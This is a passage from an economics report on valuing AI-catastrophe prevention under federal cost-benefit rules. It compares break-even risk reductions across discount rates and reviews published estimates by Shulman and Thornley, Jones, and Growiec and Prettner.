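In the example, 340 million deaths at $10 million each come to $3.4 quadrillion. For the 30-year profile at 7 percent, the average factor is 0.414. The program must therefore lower the probability by $100 billion / ($3.4 quadrillion × 0.414), which is 0.0071 percentage points, or about 1 in 14,000. The table gives the required reduction for each combination, in percentage points.

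| Timing profile | 2 percent | 3 percent | 7 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even over 10 years | 0.0033 | 0.0034 | 0.0042 |
| Even over 30 years | 0.0039 | 0.0045 | 0.0071 |
| Even over 100 years | 0.0068 | 0.0093 | 0.0206 |

The highest required risk reduction is about six times the lowest. The discount rate affects whether a program passes only if its true risk reduction lies between the lowest and highest figures in that profile's row. In the 30-year profile, a program that lowers the risk by 0.003 percentage points fails at all three rates, and one that lowers it by 0.01 percentage points passes at all three.

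#### Two unknown inputs

It is hard to judge directly whether a program would lower the risk by 0.007 percentage points. The judgment is easier if the analyst separately estimates the total risk and the share of it the program would remove.

OMB uses a hypothetical pollution rule to show how to handle two unknowns. The rule costs $200 million a year and provides $190 million in benefits from preventing deaths, so it needs another $10 million in health benefits to break even. Pollution makes 100,000 people miss two days of work or school each year, but the agency doesn't know how many of those 200,000 days the rule would prevent or what a day is worth. The rule breaks even if it prevents all of them and a day is worth $50, half of them at $100, or a tenth at $500. These combinations form a line between positive and negative net benefits.

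The two unknowns multiply in the same way for the AI program. The next table shows the share of total risk that the program must remove to break even under the 100-year profile, for three estimates of that risk from the previous section.

| Estimate of total AI risk | 2 percent | 3 percent | 7 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent (concerned group, 2023) | 0.03 percent of the risk | 0.05 percent | 0.10 percent |
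| 10 percent (Toby Ord, 2020) | 0.07 percent | 0.09 percent | 0.21 percent |
| 0.12 percent (skeptics, 2023) | 5.7 percent | 7.8 percent | 17 percent |

These estimates cover slightly different periods, but the choice between them affects the required share far more than the discount rate does. Raising the rate from 2 to 7 percent triples the share, while replacing the concerned group's estimate with the skeptics' multiplies it by about 170.

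Someone who agrees with Ord would reject the program because of the discount rate only if they thought that $100 billion would remove between one and two thousandths of the risk. At a 2 percent discount rate, someone who agrees with the skeptics would support the program only if they thought it could remove at least 5 percent of all AI risk. At the higher rate, it would have to remove 17 percent. Even 5 percent is a lot to expect from one program, and 17 percent is much more.

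#### The danger of a low threshold

A requirement of 1 in 14,000 looks easy to meet, which is a weakness of the method. With 340 million lives at stake, the threshold is tiny for almost any program, including useless ones. If the program cost $1 trillion instead of $100 billion, it would need to lower the risk by only 0.07 percentage points in the 30-year profile at 7 percent. OMB cautions agencies not to imply that they know whether net benefits are positive when they do not.

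A break-even figure is therefore useful only with an argument that the program would reach it. One way to make that argument is to trace the steps by which the program would prevent a catastrophe and estimate each one. Suppose the total risk is 10 percent over a century, a tenth of it comes from the kind of failure that a set of tests looks for, and the tests would prevent one in a hundred of those failures. The cut in probability is then

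10 percent × 1/10 × 1/100 = 0.01 percentage points

This is the figure assumed for the program at the start. In the 100-year profile, it is just above the requirement at 3 percent and about half the requirement at 7 percent. The three factors are still guesses, but a reviewer can dispute each one separately and ask for evidence, such as how often similar tests have caught known faults.

### Reporting the results

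Discounting three profiles at the required rates of 3 and 7 percent gives six results. An agency could add results at 2 percent as a further test. It should also publish the undiscounted costs and benefits for each year.

OMB generally wants agencies to present annualized amounts as well. An annualized amount is the constant yearly sum with the same present value, and the analyst finds it by dividing the present value by the sum of the discount factors. For the 30-year profile, the results are:

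| Per year for 30 years | 2 percent | 3 percent | 7 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | $11.3 billion | $11.3 billion | $11.3 billion |
| Costs | $4.5 billion | $5.1 billion | $8.1 billion |
| Net benefits | $6.9 billion | $6.2 billion | $3.3 billion |

When the figures are annualized, the discount rate appears to change the cost instead of the benefit. The benefit is already the same every year, so annualizing it returns the original amount. The up-front cost is like a loan that the public repays over 30 years, with larger payments at a higher rate. Dividing annualized benefits by annualized costs gives the same ratios as before.

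OMB asks for a central estimate with 5th and 95th percentile bounds where possible. The bounds should describe the analyst's uncertainty about the expected benefit, which depends on the cut in probability, the timing and the VSL. If they described what the program prevents, both would be zero, because in 9,999 cases out of 10,000 it prevents no catastrophe.

For rules with yearly effects of $1 billion or more, OMB also wants a full probability distribution of the effects when that is feasible. When the science is too uncertain for that, agencies may present separate scenarios without saying how likely each one is. The three timing profiles could serve as those scenarios.

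The results also need rounding. OMB points out that an estimate of $222 million implies accuracy to within half a million dollars. The figures here are exact enough for a reader to check the arithmetic, but an agency should write "about $250 billion" instead of $254 billion, and perhaps give only the order of magnitude if it has little evidence for the reduction in the probability of catastrophe.

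### Mistakes a reviewer should look for

The most damaging mistakes are likely to be in the probability, where a small difference in wording can change the result by a large multiple. "Lowers a 10 percent risk by 0.01 percent" means a cut of 0.001 percentage points, which saves 3,400 expected lives, too few for the program's benefits to exceed its costs at any of the discount rates. A reviewer should also check whether the stated cut is a total or applies every year. If it is a total of 0.01 percentage points and an analyst counts it in each of 30 years, the benefit will be 30 times too large.

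An analysis can include all of a program's costs but end before many of its benefits arrive. In the 100-year profile, an analysis that stops after 20 years counts the whole $100 billion cost but only a fifth of the risk reduction. At a 2 percent discount rate, the present value of the benefit is then $56 billion, which is less than the cost, although it is $147 billion over the full 100 years.

Using a single date instead of a range of dates can also reverse the result. If the three profiles are equally likely, the average present value at 7 percent is ($239 billion + $141 billion + $49 billion) / 3, or about $143 billion, and the program passes. The benefit arrives in about year 24 on average, but $340 billion in that year is worth about $67 billion at 7 percent, so an analyst who used the average date would wrongly reject the program.

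Finally, a reviewer should check that the analysis counts each benefit once. OMB divides effects into those with a dollar value, those with only a number and those with neither, and each effect belongs in just one group. If the table already includes the $340 billion, the 34,000 expected lives can be cited as the basis for that figure but not as a further benefit. Deaths abroad can appear separately if the agency has not given them a dollar value.

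## How much the rate changes published estimates

The main published estimates of the value of preventing an AI catastrophe support the same decision at discount rates of 2, 3 and 7 percent. The rate matters far more in estimates that place the harm a century away. If the preventive measure is to delay AI, a lower rate can count against it.

### Shulman and Thornley at three rates

Shulman and Thornley estimate that their package against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. The table shows the present value of its benefit (an expected 181,500 American lives saved, worth $1.27 trillion) if it comes in year ten. It also shows how much the package would have to reduce the probability of catastrophe to break even.

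| Discount rate | Present value of the benefit | Relative to the $400 billion cost | Break-even cut in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | $1,042 billion | 2.6 times | 0.038 percentage points |
| 3 percent | $945 billion | 2.4 times | 0.042 percentage points |
| 7 percent | $646 billion | 1.6 times | 0.062 percentage points |

The package passes a cost-benefit test at discount rates up to about 12 percent, but the result for a more expensive measure could depend on the rate. Shulman and Thornley mention a hypothetical $1 trillion measure that lowers the risk by the same 0.1 percentage points, and they consider it too expensive for the United States alone. It fails the test at 7 and 3 percent but narrowly passes at 2 percent.

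Shulman and Thornley also try a stricter way of valuing lives, based on what health analysts consider worth paying for a year of life in full health. At $100,000 a year, the benefit is $412 billion at a 7 percent discount rate, barely more than the cost, and $665 billion at 2 percent. At the older benchmark of $50,000, the package as a whole fails the cost-benefit test at all three discount rates, although they believe many of its parts would still pass.

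These estimates count the whole cost at the start, but most of it would recur. About $176 billion is a federal request for pandemic preparedness, extended from five years to ten, and $104 billion is the running cost of a network that checks water for new pathogens. If the costs and the risk reduction were spread evenly over the decade, the benefit would be 3.2 times the cost at every discount rate.

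### How the ratio rises from 1.6 to 20

Shulman and Thornley regard their first calculation as very cautious. With inputs they find more reasonable, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs. They change three inputs, and the table shows these changes one at a time.

| Change | Multiplies the ratio by | Ratio after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 1.6 |
| Cut in probability of 0.5 percentage points instead of 0.1 | 5 | 8.2 |
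| VSL of $11.8 million instead of $7 million | 1.69 | 13.7 |
| Discount rate of 3 percent instead of 7 percent | 1.46 | 20.1 |

The discount rate has the smallest effect on the ratio. Lowering it further, to 2 percent, would raise the ratio only from 20 to 22, and keeping it at 7 percent would leave the ratio at nearly 14.

Most of the increase comes from the larger cut in probability, which is a judgment. Shulman and Thornley defend the smaller figure by imagining a huge number of worlds that resemble ours as far as anyone can tell. They think the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them, and they call that a low bar. They give no comparable argument for five in a thousand, which would be more than a quarter of the total risk they estimate for the decade, about 1.85 percent.

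### The small share of AI in the package

The items that Shulman and Thornley list add up to $319.6 billion, which they round up to $400 billion. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the $319.6 billion, or about 3 percent. Pandemic measures account for 94 percent.

The risk is divided very differently. Shulman and Thornley derive a total of 1.85 percent per decade from Toby Ord's estimates, of which about 1.05 points come from AI, 0.30 from engineered pandemics and 0.51 from nuclear war. If the AI work achieved nothing, the other measures would have to remove about 60 percent of the pandemic and nuclear risk to lower the total by 0.5 percentage points. The required share would be somewhat lower in practice, because Ord's pandemic figure covers only existential catastrophes. The higher estimate therefore seems to rely on a large effect from the $10 billion for AI, but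 Shulman and Thornley do not say how much each part of the package contributes.

For this reason, neither 1.6 nor 20 is a benefit-cost ratio for AI safety, but their inputs can be used to calculate a break-even figure for the AI portion. A $10 billion program whose benefit comes in year ten breaks even if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.0015 percentage points at a 7 percent discount rate, or by 0.0009 percentage points at 2 percent. Both reductions are less than one five-hundredth of the AI risk that Ord's estimate implies for the decade.

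Past losses also support the pandemic measures. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would then be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures cost. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, so an agency could defend most of the package without forecasting an unprecedented event, which it could not do for the AI measures.

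### Was 7 percent the wrong rate?

One can fairly object that Shulman and Thornley should not have used 7 percent, because that rate includes compensation for investment risk as well as for waiting. But using 2 percent, and raising the cost to $480 billion to account for the shadow price of capital, only increases the ratio of benefit to cost from 1.6 to 2.2. They chose 7 percent to show that the package passes a cost-benefit test even under unfavorable assumptions, and it was a sensible choice for that purpose. It is also the rate that now applies to federal spending.

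A more serious objection is that officials reviewing the analysis, or a court, might find the estimated cut in risk too speculative. The result depends heavily on that estimate because the calculation counts only American deaths, only within ten years and at a high discount rate. A lower discount rate helps somewhat, since it reduces the cut needed to justify the package from 0.062 to 0.038 percentage points. If the true cut is 0.05 points, the package passes at the lower rate but fails at the higher one. If it is 0.01 points, the package fails at all three rates, and an agency would have to count foreign lives or smaller disasters to justify it.

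### Jones on how much to spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks what share of national income should go to reducing that risk. He models a typical American who divides each year's income between consumption and safety for ten years. The person then faces a one-time risk of extinction and, if it does not happen, lives out the rest of their life.

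His baseline assumptions are as follows:

- The chance of extinction is 1 percent without any spending, and spending can remove at most half of it.
- Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- The remaining life of a 40-year-old is worth $10 million today. Ten years later, with 30 of the 40 years left, it is worth $7.5 million.
- A discount rate of 1 percent a year reduces this to about $6.8 million, or roughly 120 times yearly consumption per person.

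The best level of spending is the point at which another dollar for safety buys exactly one dollar's worth of survival. If s is the share of income spent on safety, the baseline comes down to one equation:

e^(6.93 × s) = 6.93 × 0.005 × 122 × (1 − s)^2

Here 0.005 is the removable risk, 122 is the more exact value of remaining life, measured in years of consumption, and 6.93 measures how effective the spending is. The left side rises with s because each additional dollar removes less risk, while the right side falls because each dollar matters more to people who have less left to consume. The two sides are equal when s is 15.8 percent.

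That spending comes to about $13,000 per person each year for ten years, and it lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones compares it with COVID-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. He adds that nobody thinks the pandemic response was optimal.

Because the inputs are uncertain, Jones ran 10 million simulations. He drew the initial risk from a range of 0 to 2 percent, the removable share from 0 to 100 percent, and the period from 5 to 20 years. He also varied the value of life and the effectiveness of spending.

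| | Risk up to 2 percent | Risk up to 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Average best share of GDP | 8.1 percent | 20.7 percent |
| Simulations where at least 1 percent of GDP is best | 65.1 percent | 86.5 percent |
| Simulations where spending nothing is best | 33.1 percent | 12.8 percent |

One percent of GDP is about $290 billion a year, roughly seven times the yearly cost of Shulman and Thornley's package. Jones reaches this result without giving any weight to future generations. Spending nothing is best when the risk is small and money does little to reduce it, as would be the case if the initial risk were 0.1 percent and the other inputs stayed at their baseline values.

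### Discounting well-being and discounting money

Jones discounted utility, the economist's term for well-being, at 1 percent in every simulation. This rate is not directly comparable to OMB's rates, which apply to money and have all been higher. It covers only the preference for having well-being sooner, and leaves out the fact that an extra dollar will matter less to people who are richer.

The Ramsey formula, which the British government uses to set its discount rate, converts one into the other:

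money rate = utility rate + (curvature × growth in consumption)

Curvature, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises, is 1.0 in the British calculation and 2 in Jones's model. With a curvature of 2 and consumption growth of 2 percent a year, Jones's 1 percent discount rate for utility is equivalent to a 5 percent rate for money, which is closer to OMB's 7 percent rate than to its 2 percent rate.

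He avoids most of this problem by stating the value of the remaining life in today's dollars. An agency would instead take the value in the year of the harm and discount it at a money rate. The next table gives the best share of GDP to spend each year if his equation uses the agency's method, assuming that the remaining life is worth $7.5 million in year 10 and $5 million in year 20.

| Extinction risk comes in | Jones's assumption | 2 percent | 3 percent | 7 percent |
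|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 10 | 15.8 percent | 14.8 percent | 13.7 percent | 9.6 percent |
| Year 20 | 10.2 percent | 9.0 percent | 7.8 percent | 3.0 percent |

At OMB's highest rate, the best share of GDP to spend on prevention is still far above 1 percent. A rate of 7 percent would reduce that share to zero in some of Jones's simulations where the risk is small or spending is ineffective.

### Objections to Jones's estimate

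Two economists prepared discussions of the paper, and their criticisms affect the result more than the discount rate does.

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, questions whether society values preventing extinction as much as preventing the same number of separate deaths. She generously estimates that the United States has spent $3 billion on deflecting asteroids. By her rough calculation, this lowered the chance of a strike that wipes out the US population by 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. With 340 million people, that is about $0.75 million per expected life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's baseline.

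If the lower value is right, the best share of GDP to spend in Jones's baseline falls to zero. But low spending does not show that people care little about extinction. Chevalier cites a 2023 survey in which only 9 percent of adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defense. She suggests that the public may struggle to judge very small probabilities, and that countries may be waiting for others to pay. An asteroid defense or a method for making AI safe protects everyone, including countries that contribute nothing.

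Her own estimate also depends on discounting. She assumes that the risk has been halved permanently but counts only ten years of benefit. If a single payment of $3 billion bought the permanent reduction, the cost per discounted life would be about $515,000 at a 7 percent discount rate and $147,000 at 2 percent. If maintaining the reduction instead requires the 2025 budget of roughly $300 million every year, the cost is about $735,000 per life at any discount rate, because costs and benefits fall in the same years.

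Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, calls the paper admirably bold but doubts the comparison with COVID-19. (The slides are dated 2023, which must be a mistake, since the paper is from 2025.) He argues that the pandemic clearly killed people and the cost of fighting it was well defined, whereas AI risk is more speculative and it is less clear what the spending would achieve. For climate change, where the probabilities are easier to predict, he puts current US spending on prevention at about 0.6 to 1.2 percent. He also asks whether the surveys of AI researchers exaggerate the risk.

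Lashkari also points out that Jones fixes the spending once, while in reality people would learn about the danger as AI develops. Waiting for better information could then be valuable, which would be a reason to spend less at first. But Lashkari adds that people may be averse to ambiguity and, when they do not know the true probability, want to guard against the worst plausible one, which would be a reason to spend more.

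### Growiec and Prettner's range of rates

Growiec and Prettner vary the discount rate in the April 2026 revision of their paper. They imagine a planner who maximizes humanity's total well-being over an unlimited future. Without transformative AI, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year. With AI that serves human interests, it grows by 30 percent a year in their main example. Extinction reduces well-being to zero.

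The main example uses a utility discount rate of 3 percent, with tests at 0.2, 1 and 5 percent. With ordinary growth and a utility curvature of 1, utility rates of 0.2, 1, 3 and 5 percent correspond to money rates of about 2, 2.8, 4.8 and 6.8 percent, so they happen to cover almost the same range as OMB's 2 to 7 percent. The ranges no longer match if AI raises growth to 30 percent, because the formula then gives money rates above 30 percent.

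The table shows what share of consumption the planner would give up every year, forever, to remove a risk entirely. It assumes growth of 30 percent and a curvature of 1.

| Risk removed | 0.2 percent | 1 percent | 3 percent | 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain extinction in 100 years | nearly all | nearly all | 92 percent | 27 percent |
| 10 percent chance of immediate extinction | nearly all | 98 percent | 87 percent | 81 percent |
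| 1 percent chance of immediate extinction and 1 percent chance of extinction in 50 years | 96 percent | 52 percent | 25 percent | 18 percent |

Raising the discount rate from 3 to 5 percent hardly affects the value of removing an immediate risk, but it cuts the value of preventing extinction in 100 years by more than two thirds. Well-being a century away keeps about 5 percent of its weight at a 3 percent rate and less than 1 percent at a 5 percent rate. The value of removing an immediate risk still depends somewhat on the rate, because immediate extinction would also destroy all later well-being.

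All of these shares are far larger than actual spending. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent $50 million in 2020 on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Their conclusion that society spends too little holds at every rate they tested. But the shares are for removing a risk completely, which no known program does. An agency would still need to estimate how much its own measure reduces the risk, and their paper does not help with that.

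In an earlier paper, *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that extinction risk itself raises the discount rate. They find that people who face this risk become more impatient, because the future they would be saving for may never come. A greater threat therefore weakens the incentive to prevent it. An individual's risk of death has less of this effect, since people can partly offset it by having children.

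In the model, a constant yearly risk of extinction from other causes adds to the discount rate, so a 1 percent risk would raise a 3 percent rate to 4 percent. An analyst should add only risks that the measure leaves in place and that the rate does not already include. Adding the risk that the measure removes would make the measure look less valuable the more danger it averts.

### When a lower rate counts against prevention

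Except for measures that only postpone a catastrophe, a lower discount rate has so far made prevention look better or made no difference, because the costs came no later than the benefits. If a measure delays AI, people would also go without the growth and medical advances that AI might bring. Those losses lie in the future, so a lower rate gives them more weight too.

Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing AI risk would affect AI development, which makes this cost hard to avoid. Shulman and Thornley mention it when they argue against going beyond ordinary cost-benefit analysis, saying that very cautious regulation might deprive people of cures for diseases.

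Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, models the choice directly. In his simpler version, AI raises consumption by 10 percent for each year of use and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction each time. All the growth and all the risk come at once, and the survivors then enjoy the higher consumption forever. Society should keep using AI until

value of a year of life / yearly consumption = growth rate / yearly risk

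The left side of the formula is about 6 in the United States today and rises as people get richer, and the right side is 10. With a curvature of 2, the two are equal after 4.5 years of AI use, at a total extinction risk of 4 percent. The discount rate does not appear in the formula because extinction would destroy the same future years that growth would improve, so discounting reduces the loss and the gain by the same proportion.

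In the richer version, society either adopts AI, with a single risk of extinction at that moment, or never adopts it. Jones calculates that the highest risk worth taking is 4.9 percent, given a utility discount rate of 1 percent after subtracting the birth rate, a curvature of 2 and growth of 10 percent. If AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent, the limit rises to 29 percent. The other figures in the table come from applying his formula to other rates.

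| Utility discount rate, minus the birth rate | Highest acceptable risk if AI brings only growth | If AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 5.7 percent | 14 percent |
| 3 percent | 5.7 percent | 18 percent |
| 1 percent (Jones) | 4.9 percent | 29 percent |
| 0 percent | 3.5 percent | 52 percent |

If AI brings only growth, a lower discount rate makes society accept less risk of catastrophe. Ordinary growth would eventually make people rich anyway, and extra income adds little once they are, so AI's advantage is largely temporary. A lower rate also gives more weight to the long future that would be at risk. If AI also permanently lowers mortality, its advantage never ends, and a lower rate makes society accept more risk to get it. In the extreme case Jones reports, where consumption immediately becomes infinite and the discount rate is −0.45 percent, the acceptable risk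 is 91 percent.

That figure partly reflects population growth, since the model holds the birth rate constant while fewer people die. Jones checks this using a population with the same number of births each year. If AI doubles lifespans and nobody discounts the future, a planner who maximizes total well-being accepts a risk of up to 50 percent. An agency that counted only people alive today would accept much less risk.

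Growiec and Prettner also find that patience can raise or lower the extinction risk a planner accepts. With a curvature of 1 and 30 percent growth, lowering the utility rate from 5 to 0.2 percent raises the acceptable risk of immediate extinction from 34 to 88 percent. With a curvature of 1.5, which they consider more realistic, the same change lowers the acceptable risk from 0.28 to 0.08 percent. (One passage of their paper gives the result at 3 percent as 0.0028 percent, but their table shows 0.28 percent.) If extinction is certain but comes later, patience makes the planner more cautious at either curvature. At 1.5, the earliest acceptable extinction date moves from 118 to 3,567 years after an AI takeover.

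These models compare adopting AI with never adopting it, but a realistic policy would more likely postpone it. Jones acknowledges that a delay may be best if the risk can be lowered in the meantime. Suppose companies would otherwise deploy very capable AI in year 10, and it would halve the death rate, as Jones assumes. In a country of 340 million people, that saves 1.7 million lives a year, so a five-year delay results in 8.5 million more deaths in years 11 to 15. The table shows by how many percentage points the delay must lower the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone in the country for the lives saved to equal the lives lost.

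| When the catastrophe would come | 2 percent | 3 percent | 7 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 10, at deployment | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Evenly over years 11 to 40 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 5.0 |

The rates here are money rates, as in OMB's guidance. The VSL cancels because the costs and benefits of delay are both measured in lives. A lower rate makes the delay slightly harder to justify in the first row, where the lost medical gains come after the averted catastrophe, but easier to justify in the second, where most of the averted harm comes after the lost gains.

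The required cuts are large because halving the death rate is a very optimistic assumption. The example leaves out lost economic growth, which would make the delay more costly, and any remaining risk that the delay only postpones. It also values every death equally. Many of the people better medicine would save are old, so counting years of life instead would probably make the delay easier to justify at all three rates.

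## Adjusting for income growth, risk and AI-driven interest rates

People pay more for safety as they get richer, so the value of a statistical life (VSL) will probably be higher in the year of a catastrophe than it is today. The calculations so far hold the VSL constant. Letting it grow by 1 percent a year has nearly the same effect as lowering the discount rate by one percentage point. Adjusting for risk can raise or lower the discount rate. An economy transformed by AI could also have interest rates well above any that OMB has prescribed.

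### Income growth and the net rate

Agencies link the VSL to income with an elasticity, the percentage by which the VSL rises when real income rises by 1 percent. The Department of Transportation and the Department of Health and Human Services use 1.0, so their VSL grows at the same rate as real income. EPA has long used a central value of 0.4 in its air-pollution analyses. Agencies revise these defaults, so the figures are worth checking against their latest guidance.

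If the VSL grows at rate g, preventing one death in year t is worth

VSL × (1 + g)^t / (1 + r)^t

This equals today's VSL discounted at a lower, net rate:

net rate = (1 + r) / (1 + g) − 1

At a 7 percent discount rate and 1 percent VSL growth, for example, the net rate is 1.07 / 1.01 − 1, or 5.9 percent. The table rows that list an elasticity are based on assumed real income growth of 1.5 percent a year.

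| Yearly growth of the VSL | Net rate at 2 percent | At 3 percent | At 7 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 percent | 3.0 percent | 7.0 percent |
| 0.6 percent (elasticity of 0.4) | 1.4 percent | 2.4 percent | 6.4 percent |
| 1.0 percent | 1.0 percent | 2.0 percent | 5.9 percent |
| 1.5 percent (elasticity of 1.0) | 0.5 percent | 1.5 percent | 5.4 percent |

The program in the earlier example costs $100 billion and has undiscounted benefits of $340 billion. If the VSL grows 1 percent a year, the latest year the benefits can arrive for the program to break even moves from year 62 to year 124 at a 2 percent discount rate, and from year 41 to year 62 at 3 percent. At 7 percent, it moves only from year 18 to year 21.

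Whether the program's benefit exceeds its cost can depend on the elasticity. Under the timing from the LEAP experts' answers for rapid AI progress, the benefit at a 7 percent discount rate was $93 billion, slightly less than the cost. If incomes grow by 1.5 percent a year, an elasticity of 0.4 raises the benefit to about $100 billion, almost exactly the cost, and an elasticity of 1.0 raises it to about $113 billion.

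For harm in a single known year, VSL growth multiplies the benefit of prevention by the same amount at every discount rate. If VSL grows 1 percent a year, the multiple for year 30 is 1.35. The present value at a 2 percent discount rate is therefore still 4.2 times the present value at 7 percent.

Raising the VSL as incomes grow does not count growth twice, even though one reason for discounting is that people will be richer later. Richer people will value an extra dollar less, which is reflected in the discount rate, and they will also give up more dollars for the same safety, which is why the VSL rises.

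The net rate applies only to benefits that the analyst values with the VSL. If a testing rule costs companies a fixed real amount each year, the analyst still discounts those costs at the ordinary rate. Using the net rate would overstate them and could make the rule fail a cost-benefit test.

### Benefits that arrive in good or bad times

The 7 percent rate includes compensation for risk. Private investments tend to pay best when the economy is doing well, which is when people need the money least, so investors demand a higher average return. People accept a lower average return on anything that pays off in bad times. For example, they buy fire insurance even though they expect to pay more in premiums than they will get back.

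Suppose a typical person will have either $120,000 or $80,000 to spend in some future year, with equal probability, and that an extra dollar matters half as much to someone with twice as much to spend. A measure that provides $2 only in the bad case has an expected benefit of $1, as does one that provides $2 only in the good case. But the first is worth as much to this person as a guaranteed $1.20, and the second as much as a guaranteed $0.80.

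An analyst can put this difference into the discount rate. In finance, the usual formula is

rate = riskless rate + beta × market risk premium

Beta measures how strongly a benefit rises and falls with the economy. In the 2023 appendix to Circular A-94, OMB multiplied a market premium of 2.5 percent by a beta of 0.45 to get its risk premium of 1.1 percentage points. It estimated the market premium from stock prices since 1960, after removing the effect of corporate debt, and based the beta on the industries most similar to government investment. A measure with a beta of −0.45 would have a discount rate of about 0.9 percent instead of 3.1 percent, below the riskless rate of 2.0 percent. OMB did not list such a rate, but it let agencies use a different premium with its approval.

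For regulations, OMB preferred to adjust the benefit. Under Circular A-4 (2023), the 2 percent rate applied to certainty equivalents ($1.20 and $0.80 in the example). OMB said that in theory these amounts should reflect whether a rule's net benefits are higher when society is otherwise better or worse off. A rule with higher net benefits in bad times would keep the 2 percent rate and have a larger certainty equivalent.

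Several commenters called this impractical and wanted a higher discount rate instead. OMB answered that estimating a beta for each rule is no easier, and that economists disagree about both the market premium and the typical beta of a regulation. It added that a higher rate is accurate only if the uncertainty grows exponentially with time. In the example, no single risk-adjusted rate fits every date, because raising the benefit from $1 to $1.20 is equivalent to lowering a 2 percent rate to 0.2 percent if the benefit comes in year 10, but only to 1.4 percent if it comes in year 30.

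#### Adjusting for risk twice

An analyst should adjust either the benefit or the discount rate for risk, but not both. The grant from earlier costs $100 million and prevents expected harm of $300 million in twenty years. If its benefits come mostly when the economy is doing well, their certainty equivalent might be $240 million.

| Method | Present value of the benefit |
|---|---|
| Risk in the rate: $300 million at 3.1 percent | $163 million |
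| Risk in the benefit: $240 million at 2.0 percent | $162 million |
| Risk in both: $240 million at 3.1 percent | $130 million |

The first two methods give the same result here because the numbers happen to match over twenty years. The third deducts for the same risk twice and so understates the value by a fifth. Discounting the $240 million at 7 percent also deducts for risk twice, since that rate already includes compensation for risk.

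The error can also inflate a benefit. If the grant pays off in bad times and its certainty equivalent is $360 million, the correct present value at 2.0 percent is $242 million. An analyst who also lowers the rate to 0.9 percent gets $301 million.

### Why the insurance argument weakens for extinction

Preventing a catastrophe with many survivors is, in part, a benefit that arrives in bad times. If an AI system killed a tenth of the population and destroyed the power grid, the survivors would be poor, and each dollar of damage avoided would matter more to them than a dollar does today.

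*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) distinguishes between how extinction risk and the risk of an ordinary economic disaster affect financial assets. In an ordinary disaster, a safe bond keeps paying while people are poor and need the money, so fear of such a disaster can raise the bond's price. Fear of human extinction lowers the price, because investors presumably place no value on payments after extinction.

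The value of preventing extinction depends on how well off the people saved would be. If powerful AI has made them rich, an extra dollar matters less to them, which is a reason for a higher discount rate. But richer people will also pay more to reduce their risk of death, which raises the value of a statistical life (VSL). If income doubles, for example, an extra dollar might matter half as much while the VSL doubles, and the two effects would cancel.

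The same cancellation limits the insurance argument for lives saved in a smaller catastrophe. Survivors in a ruined economy would value a dollar highly but have few to spend on safety. The case for a rate below the riskless one is therefore strongest for avoided damage to property and income. The riskless consumption rate seems a reasonable default for saving lives, and especially for preventing extinction.

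### The Ramsey rule

The Ramsey rule, the formula that turned Jones's utility rate into a money rate, derives the discount rate from economic growth:

r = pure time preference + (aversion to inequality over time × growth)

If consumption grows by 2 percent a year and aversion to inequality over time (the curvature of the utility function) is 1, an extra dollar next year adds about 2 percent less utility than one today. Someone whose pure time preference (the rate at which they discount future utility) is 1 percent therefore needs a return of about 3 percent to be willing to save a dollar today.

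With growth of 10 percent, the same person would need 1 + (1 × 10), or 11 percent. A dollar in year 30 is worth $0.41 today at 3 percent and $0.04 at 11 percent. The next table keeps pure time preference at 1 percent and varies the aversion across the range economists usually assume.

| Aversion to inequality over time | Rate with 2 percent growth | Rate with 10 percent growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 percent | 6 percent |
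| 1 | 3 percent | 11 percent |
| 2 | 5 percent | 21 percent |
| 5 | 11 percent | 51 percent |

Uncertainty about growth lowers these rates, because people save more when they fear a bad outcome. In a common version of the rule, the reduction is half the variance of growth times the square of the aversion. With an aversion of 2 and a standard deviation of growth of 10 percentage points, the rate falls by 2 percentage points, from 21 percent to 19 percent.

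### Chow, Halperin and Mazlish on AI and interest rates

If investors expected AI to transform the economy soon, long-term real interest rates should already be higher. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that this holds whether investors expect AI to bring rapid growth or human extinction. People who expect to be much richer, or to die, have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract savings. For the rapid growth case, the paper uses growth of 30 percent a year, which gives a real interest rate of 31 percent under the Ramsey rule with the inputs above. In the extinction case, the risk works like a higher pure time preference.

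They prefer interest rates to stock prices as a signal because extinction would make shares worthless while faster growth might raise their value, so the two expectations could offset each other. Faster growth might even lower share prices by itself, since investors would discount future profits at a higher rate.

#### Their evidence

To test the link with growth, they used yields on inflation-protected bonds and, for 89 countries, ordinary bond yields minus professional forecasts of inflation. In the inflation-protected data, ten-year real yields were about 0.65 percentage points higher when expected consumption growth was one point higher. Across all their regressions on changes over time, the average effect of an extra point of growth was 0.53 points.

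That supports the direction the Ramsey rule predicts but suggests a weaker effect than an aversion of 1 would produce. At 0.53, a rise in growth from 2 to 10 percent would raise interest rates by about 4 points instead of 8. Expected growth also explained little of the variation in yields, 10 percent or less in most of the regressions. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that much else affects interest rates, and they had not finished a planned test of causation in their 2023 text.

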